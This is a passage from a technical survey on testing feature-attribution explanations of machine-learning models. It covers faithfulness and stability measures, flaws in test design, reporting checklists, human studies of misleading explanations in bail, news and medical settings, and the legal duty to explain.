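Here $I$ is a random change to the input that the tester considers meaningful, such as removing a square from an image. The first term is the fall in the score that the attribution predicts, and the second is the actual fall. In the loan example, suppose the score is $f(x) = x_2$, the postcode, and the explanation is always $(1, 0)$. At the input $(1, 1)$, let $I$ set either income or postcode to zero with equal probability. The explanation predicts a fall of 1 for income and 0 for postcode, but the actual falls are 0 and 1, so the infidelity is 1. The correct attribution, $(0, 1)$, has an infidelity of 0.

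The formula treats each feature's attribution as a slope, the change in the score per unit change in that feature. Methods such as gradient times input already multiply the slope by the feature's value, so the tester has to adjust $I$ for them. Yeh and colleagues report the two kinds of attribution separately.

Bhatt and colleagues measure faithfulness as a correlation. They choose many random sets of features, replace the features in each set with baseline values, and correlate the fall in the output with the sum of the set's attributions. If the attributions are correct except that they are all ten times too large, the correlation is still perfect, but infidelity penalises the error heavily. Correlation therefore suits readers who care only about the relative importance of features.

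The table shows Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet results for attributions multiplied by the input. They designed the last method, Square, to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed, and they measured infidelity here in the same way.

| Method | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity with SmoothGrad | Infidelity with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.16 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
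| Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Square | 1.33 | 0.04 | Not tested | Not tested |

SmoothGrad roughly halved the sensitivity without increasing infidelity, so greater stability need not make an explanation less faithful. But Square did best on infidelity and worst on sensitivity. Guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the class, still had lower infidelity than the gradient. Infidelity values aren't comparable across datasets because they are in squared units of the model's score. For example, the gradient's infidelity of 16 on CIFAR-10 does not mean it is 64 times less faithful there.

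Yeh and colleagues tested infidelity on two networks, each trained to rely on a known feature. One used a picture of a bird or frog, and the other used a caption beside it. They then asked 16 people which half of the image each network had used. People were right 88% of the time when they saw the explanation with the lowest infidelity, but close to chance when they saw the gradient or integrated gradients. However, the perturbation $I$ in this test removed exactly one half of the image, so the explanation with the lowest infidelity had been fitted to the same question people were answering.

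Infidelity shares a weakness with other tests that remove features. An image with a missing square is unlike the training data, and the network's output may change for that reason alone. Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which masks the features the explanation scores highest throughout the dataset, trains a new network, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss after random masking. The new network has seen masked images in training, so their unfamiliarity no longer explains the result. However, ROAR requires a lot of computation and tests a different network from the one explained. If two columns contain the same information and the original network used only one, removing that column would not lower the new network's accuracy, even though the explanation was right to score it highly.

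*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) examined how consistently such measures rank explanation methods from one image to the next. It found no set of measures that was best overall and concluded that the right set depends on the dataset and model. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier study by Tomsett and co-authors in which the best method by one measure was often the worst by another.

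### Requiring the model's score to be close

Most of these tests require the label to stay the same but let the score behind it move. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that such tests partly measure how well the network was trained. Let $F_y(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class $y$, its score before conversion to a probability. They count an image $\tilde{x}$ as similar to $x$ only if

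$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness or OSR, is the average of $\|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x})\|_2$ over such images. Lower values mean greater stability.

Adding random noise is a poor way to find these images. In one example, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. A tester could discard the misclassified copies, but the rest would all be nearly the same distance from the original.

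Kiourti and colleagues use a generative adversarial network. One network generates images from random numbers while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Here the "real" images are about 1,500 copies of the image under test, so the generator learns to produce variations on it. Extra terms in the generator's training loss are meant to keep the predicted class the same and control the difference in the logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

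The researchers trained two networks on each of three datasets, one properly and the other for only one or two passes through the data. The networks' accuracies were, respectively, 99% and 69% on handwritten digits, 84% and 57% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on X-rays. The researchers then ranked the explanation methods by stability on each network.

Ranking the explanation methods by Bhatt and colleagues' sensitivity measure gave different orders for well-trained and poorly trained networks. Integrated gradients ranked last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the poorly trained one. Guided backpropagation ranked third on the well-trained X-ray network and last on the poorly trained one. The ranking by OSR was the same for both networks on every dataset, and Kiourti and colleagues conclude that OSR measures the explanation method and not the network.

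Requiring a similar score is a good idea, but the experiments set the tolerance $\delta$ at 5.0, which is very loose. If the other logits stay the same, lowering one by 5 divides the odds of that class by about 148, so a probability of 99% falls to 40%. An explanation might reasonably change when the probability drops that much. Dombrowski and colleagues had already used a stricter requirement, holding all the outputs nearly constant.

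The printed training loss also doesn't match the definition. Its logit term is zero when the generated image's logit is at least $\delta$ below the original's and positive when the gap is smaller, so it rewards a large gap. This could be a misprint, since a chart in the paper shows gaps of less than 5.

Ranking methods in the same order on every network is also weak evidence that a measure is right. OSR as defined does not put attributions on a common scale, so a method whose scores are ten times smaller looks ten times more stable on any network. Scale can't fully explain the constant ranking, because the sensitivity measure uses the same distance and its ranking did change. But the true ranking may also depend on the network. For example, guided backpropagation differs from the gradient only on networks with ReLUs.

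OSR is an average over generated images, and the GAN does not search for images that change the explanation, so a good OSR is little evidence that a method will withstand an attacker. In the same experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest faithfulness by Bhatt and colleagues' correlation. In Yeh and colleagues' results, however, it slightly improved infidelity.

### Mistakes in the design of a test

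A large change in an explanation after an attack means little unless we know how much the explanation changes without an attack. Random noise alone displaced most of the top pixels in the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, and rerunning LIME on the same text displaces some of the top words in its explanation. A test should therefore also rerun the explanation method on the unchanged input and on inputs with random changes of the same size as the attack.

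If a test checks only that the label stays the same, a change in confidence can also be mistaken for a change in the explanation. In one attack on a film review, the label stayed the same but the model's confidence $p$ fell from 0.98 to 0.57. For a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, the gradient of the probability is $p(1 - p)$ times the weights. The same fall in confidence would make every attribution 12.5 times larger without changing the features' relative importance. The distance between the raw attributions would be large, but their rank correlation would still be 1.

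When a search finds only small changes in an explanation, the explanation may be stable or the search may be weak. Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity by sampling random inputs, which rarely finds the worst case in high dimensions. In the one-layer example from the discussion of input dimension, an attacker who can change each value of a standard ImageNet input by up to $\epsilon$ can change $w \cdot x$ by up to $388 \epsilon$. Choosing the signs at random typically changes it by about $\epsilon$, and the best of 1,000 random choices changes it by about $3 \epsilon$, less than 1% of the maximum.

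The attack also has to target the measure the tester reports. Kamath and colleagues write that the top-k attack doesn't threaten integrated gradients on several datasets if small shifts are ignored. But that attack is designed to push pixels out of the top set, regardless of how far they move. When they changed the attack to target their own measure, it became weaker by both the old measure and the new one. They conclude that attacks on measures that tolerate small shifts need new ideas. Until someone develops an effective attack on these measures, high scores on them are not good evidence of robustness.

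Removing the limit on how much the pixels can change is a useful check on the search. The search could then turn the image into a different photograph of the same class, with a different explanation, so if it still finds nothing, it is broken.

Results for one method or network may not carry over to another, as the conflicting effects of adversarial training show. Results for defences need special care. Baniecki and Biecek illustrate the benefit of averaging explanations by using an attack aimed only at guided backpropagation. The average of three other methods resisted it, but that shows only that the attack did not transfer. Rieger and Hansen attacked the average itself and partly succeeded.

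Hand-picked images can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Even a random sample needs to be reasonably large. If an attack fails on all 30 images in a random sample, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### What to report

The table lists what a reader needs to judge or repeat a test, with each entry filled in for the CIFAR-10 experiment by Kiourti and colleagues.

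| Item | What to report | Kiourti and colleagues on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and method | Versions, training, accuracy, and the score explained | Two convolutional networks with 83.9% and 56.9% accuracy; well-known attribution methods; no software versions or layer sizes |
| Settings | Baseline, number of samples, seeds, and whether maps keep their signs or are rescaled | Mean test image as the baseline for the faithfulness test; no noise settings for SmoothGrad |
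| Inputs | How many, and how the tester chose them | No number given |
| Access | Outputs only, outputs and explanations, or the model's internals | Internals, since the GAN trains through the network |
| Budget | Largest allowed change and how to measure it | No numerical limit; training on copies keeps images close |
| Search effort | Steps, restarts, queries and time | One GAN per image, about 1,500 copies, 46 seconds |
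| Fixed quantity | What had to stay the same, and how far it drifted | Same class; logit within 5.0 |
| Measures | Several, with their spread over inputs | OSR, sensitivity, faithfulness, and the smallest change to selected features that alters the label |
| Controls | Repeated runs and random noise of equal size | Noise used to study misclassification, not as a control for the explanations |
| Failures | Inputs on which the search failed or the label changed | No count of rejected images |
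| Adaptive attacks | Attacks designed against any proposed defence | None; the paper proposes a measure, not a defence |

The explanation method's settings matter even in a test without an attacker. *SAM* (2020) studies how much attribution maps change when only those settings change. A reader who doesn't know the settings can't tell whether a map changed because of them or because the explanation is unstable.

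Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist in July 2026 for any study that uses attributions. It covers the model and the exact output explained, the features and how they are displayed, the baseline, how absent features are represented, and the integration path or sampling plan. It also includes the method's mathematical properties, seeds and error estimates, a randomisation test, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes. The checklist covers how to compute an attribution more thoroughly than the table does, but it has no items for the tester's access, the budget, the search effort, drift in the prediction, or failed and adaptive attacks.

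One sample entry reports a max-sensitivity of 0.18 at $r = 0.02$ for integrated gradients on an ImageNet classifier. This score is hard to interpret because the entry doesn't say whether $r$ limits the change to each pixel value or the total Euclidean distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the first limit lets every value change by about 5 brightness units out of 255, while the second allows only about 0.01 of a unit per value when the change is spread evenly over the image. The entry also doesn't give the number of inputs tried or say whether a program searched for the worst one.

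Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus, an open-source toolkit, for computing measures of faithfulness and stability. OpenXAI, another toolkit, supplies datasets, trained models and leaderboards, mainly for tabular data. Using the same toolkit function removes one source of variation between groups, because they all use the same formula. But both toolkits estimate stability mainly from random changes to the input, so a good score is only weak evidence that an explanation would withstand a deliberate attack. Users also choose the radius and the number of samples themselves, so a report needs to state them too, not just name the toolkit.

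Official guidance is much less specific. The US standards institute NIST lists "explanation accuracy" among its four principles of explainable AI, which means that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to explain, validate and document their models. Neither the principles nor the framework prescribes an adversarial test of the explanations. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, and a series on the robustness of neural networks, 24029, which is about the networks' outputs.

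The EU's AI Act covers explanations and attacks in different articles. Article 13 concerns whether users of a high-risk system can interpret its output, and Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their outputs or performance. It mentions manipulated inputs and training data. An explanation shown beside a prediction could arguably count as one of those outputs, but the Act does not specify this.

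## Whether misleading explanations mislead people

A misleading explanation does little harm if its reader ignores it or recognizes that it is misleading. Only experiments on people can show whether readers do so, because measures of stability and faithfulness don't test how people respond. There are far fewer of these experiments than attacks.

### A bail model that hides race and gender

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The model was a set of if-then rules that used race and gender, and it predicted 83% of test cases correctly. They generated three other sets of rules as explanations, each agreeing with the model on 97% to 99% of test cases. Rules without race and gender can match the model this closely because other features carry much of the same information.

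The participants were law students at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. In a first survey, 47 of them voted on which of 37 features a bail model should use. They most wanted it to leave out race and gender and to include earlier time in jail and missed court dates. Later, 41 of them each saw, at random, either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

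| What the student saw | Includes race and gender | Includes earlier jail time and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

With only about ten students in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance. The difference between the groups that saw race and gender and those that did not is much too large to be chance. The students' written reasons also showed that these two features drove their answers. The students were warned that the explanations showed only correlations, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender still trusted the model.

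In a follow-up, six other students could ask how the model treated different races and genders, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, and this remedy works only if the model's owner lets people ask.

### Explanations that support a wrong answer

In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) showed 200 crowdworkers 25 film reviews each. Every review came with a label, "positive" or "negative", and a Grad-CAM map of the words that supported it. For some reviews, the researchers switched the label and highlighted the words that best supported the wrong one. They excluded 60 participants who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer, leaving 3,500 answers from 140 people.

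Participants rated their agreement that the label was correct on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.74 for true labels and 3.58 for false ones (p = 0.008). Schneider and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations can fool people. But participants could read the whole review, so a gap of only 0.16 may mean that many did not read carefully. Every false label came with highlighted words, so the study also cannot show whether the highlighting made a difference.

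*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) did include that comparison. Its 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict and could revise their answer. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

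| Headline | Effect of a wrong verdict on belief | Further effect of adding reasons |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The reasons therefore made the deception considerably stronger, although the verdict alone accounts for about 70% of the total effect in both rows. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that this is because false claims are novel and emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations often confirm what people already believe, so their ratings have little reason to change.

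High scores on a test of reflective thinking did not protect participants from deceptive explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. But people believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the reasons given would not have supported the verdict even if true.

GPT-3's reasons were arguments about the headline, not accounts of what the model relied on. The experiment is still relevant to language models' written explanations, because in the tests with planted cues these were often plausible arguments for a wrong answer. GPT-3 is also an old model, and newer ones may write more convincing arguments.

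In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions from the US medical licensing exam with text from language models. They changed 27.58% of their decisions on average, and 2.81% in a harmful way. Wording alone still appeared to influence people when the models presented the same information in different words.

### Readers who ignore explanations

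Other readers pay little attention to explanations or fit them to their own beliefs. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants saw the words that a classifier used to detect fake reviews. When they could not work out why a word mattered, they ignored it or made up a reason unrelated to the model. Written descriptions of the language patterns behind these words helped, but participants tended to accept the ones that matched their own rules of thumb.

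It is hard to predict an attack's effect on people from how much it changes the explanation, because the effect also depends on how they use the explanation. Someone who ignores heat maps may be unaffected by a forged one, and someone who invents a story about a faithful heat map may still be misled. Adebayo and colleagues' study of a dog-breed classifier also found fairly weak effects.

### Heat maps in medical imaging

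Medical scans are well suited to testing heat maps because doctors can mark where the disease is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), a study led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, measured how well seven saliency methods located disease. The maps did worse than clinicians, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Grad-CAM was weakest on some of the cases where a doctor would most want help. Its gap with the human benchmark was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, and it located disease better when the network was more confident.

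A saliency map that does not highlight the disease may still be faithful if the network relied on something else, such as a hospital's tag in the image, but a doctor cannot use that map to find the disease.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, judge saliency maps on four criteria. They check how well a map locates abnormalities, whether it passes a randomisation test, and whether it stays similar when the same kind of network is retrained (repeatability) or a different kind is used (reproducibility). On X-rays of the arm, no saliency method met all four. Integrated gradients passed the tests of randomisation, repeatability and reproducibility, so it must have failed on location.

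Repeatability and reproducibility are harder to interpret than the other criteria because networks with similar accuracy can rely on different evidence. But a hospital that updates its software may want to know that the heat maps could change even if the diagnoses stay the same.

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues deliberately altered chest X-rays. Without knowing how a commercial prototype's model worked, they lowered its area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, by 8.6%. Its heat maps were unaffected, so they gave no reliable warning of the problem. Experts who tried to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time.

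Predictions from three-dimensional scans can be even harder to explain. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from three datasets. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. This is one radiologist's opinion of one network, in a paper that promotes a competing method.

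### Clinicians who see a faulty explanation

These imaging studies test the maps, not the treatment decisions doctors make with them. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested decisions in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, using tables of patient data instead of images. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI system's recommended dose, and finally with that dose and an explanation. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

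| Help available | Average dose error (units) | Confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement in accuracy from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was again not significant. The neurosurgeons were not shown any deliberately false maps, though the small benefit of a good explanation might suggest that a bad one does little harm.

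He and colleagues did test this. In ten further cases, they kept the AI's dose but randomly shuffled the features and their contributions in the explanation, without the clinicians' knowledge. The benefit of the explanation shrank and in some cases reversed, and the four junior clinicians were especially vulnerable.

This experiment is close to an explanation attack, because only the explanation changed, not the recommendation. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may reflect clinicians becoming less confident, which is a sensible reaction to a nonsensical explanation. The shuffled explanations were also designed to conflict with medical knowledge. An attacker would choose more plausible ones, so the experiment may understate the danger.

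He and colleagues added penalties that push the genuine explanations towards agreement with medical guidelines. In one case, the original explanation gave a combination of blood sugar and insulin a negative effect on the recommended dose. With a penalty added, the explanation gave it a positive effect, although the model was the same. Specialists rated 74.3% of the items in the revised explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%, but they were judging whether the items made medical sense. If the model had learned a wrong relationship, the penalty could hide an error that a doctor needs to see.

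### What an outsider can detect

A loan applicant usually gets one decision and one explanation, both from the lender. Because nobody else runs the explanation method, the lender can hide a model's bias by giving a false explanation, and does not need a model built to pass LIME and SHAP checks. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason.

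Each record is a pair $(x_l, x_d)$, where $x_l$ contains the features that the lender may use and $x_d$ those it must not. The lender makes its decision with a discriminatory model $C(x_l, x_d)$. It then finds a model $C'(x_l)$ that uses only the permitted features and gives the same answer for this one applicant, and explains that model instead. Such a model always exists, because half of all possible yes-or-no functions of $x_l$ give the required answer for any one applicant. A single explanation can therefore never reveal the discrimination.

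Comparing cases can reveal this kind of discrimination. Suppose the bouncer refuses a 62-year-old in disguise and blames the disguise, but admits a 49-year-old in the same disguise. If two people have the same $x_l$ but get different decisions, $x_d$ must have made the difference. At least one such pair exists whenever the model discriminates in this sense.

Finding a pair is difficult. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small networks on the German Credit data and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status as forbidden. Swapping all four between real applicants changed 4.25% of decisions on average, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They report that an examiner would need to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second for 99% confidence. For a detection rate $p$ per pair, the standard formula $\ln(0.01) / \ln(1 - p)$ gives about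 106 and 1,700, so their numbers seem too high. One applicant couldn't test even the lower numbers of pairs, especially if the lender limits queries, but a regulator easily could.

This test finds discrimination from the decisions alone, which supports Bordt and colleagues' view that examiners learn more from decisions than from explanations. But it finds only direct use of a forbidden feature. A lender that uses postcode as a substitute for race would make the same decision for two applicants who differ only in race, so it would pass.

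An examiner who has many of the lender's decisions and explanations can also look for inconsistencies between them. Schneider and colleagues trained 35 networks to imitate a model's reported decisions, then checked whether the model's explanations differed unusually from those of the imitations. The check reliably detected explanations in which they had randomly changed the scores by up to 80%, but it could miss smaller changes. They did not test it on false explanations designed to evade it.

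Researchers created all the deceptive explanations in these experiments. The nearest real case that Le Merrer and Trédan discuss is Facebook's feature that tells users why they see an advert. Andreou and co-authors found its explanations incomplete and potentially misleading, but this does not show that Facebook intended to deceive anyone. Still, the lack of known attacks is only weak reassurance, because someone who receives a single false explanation usually cannot tell that it is false.

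### The legal duty to explain

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people request a "clear and meaningful" explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation, but may depend on a supplier's software to generate it. The article does not prescribe a test of whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

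The proof by Le Merrer and Trédan implies that the recipient cannot verify such an explanation on her own. Her right to an explanation still has some value, because other evidence can contradict a false one. For example, two rejected applicants can compare their letters, or a regulator can test the stated reason on other records. Schneider and colleagues want the law to give access to the model itself to auditors, who could then recompute the explanations and compare them with the ones people received. Auditors would also have to check which features the model uses, because the misleading rules in the bail study agreed with the model on about 98% of cases.
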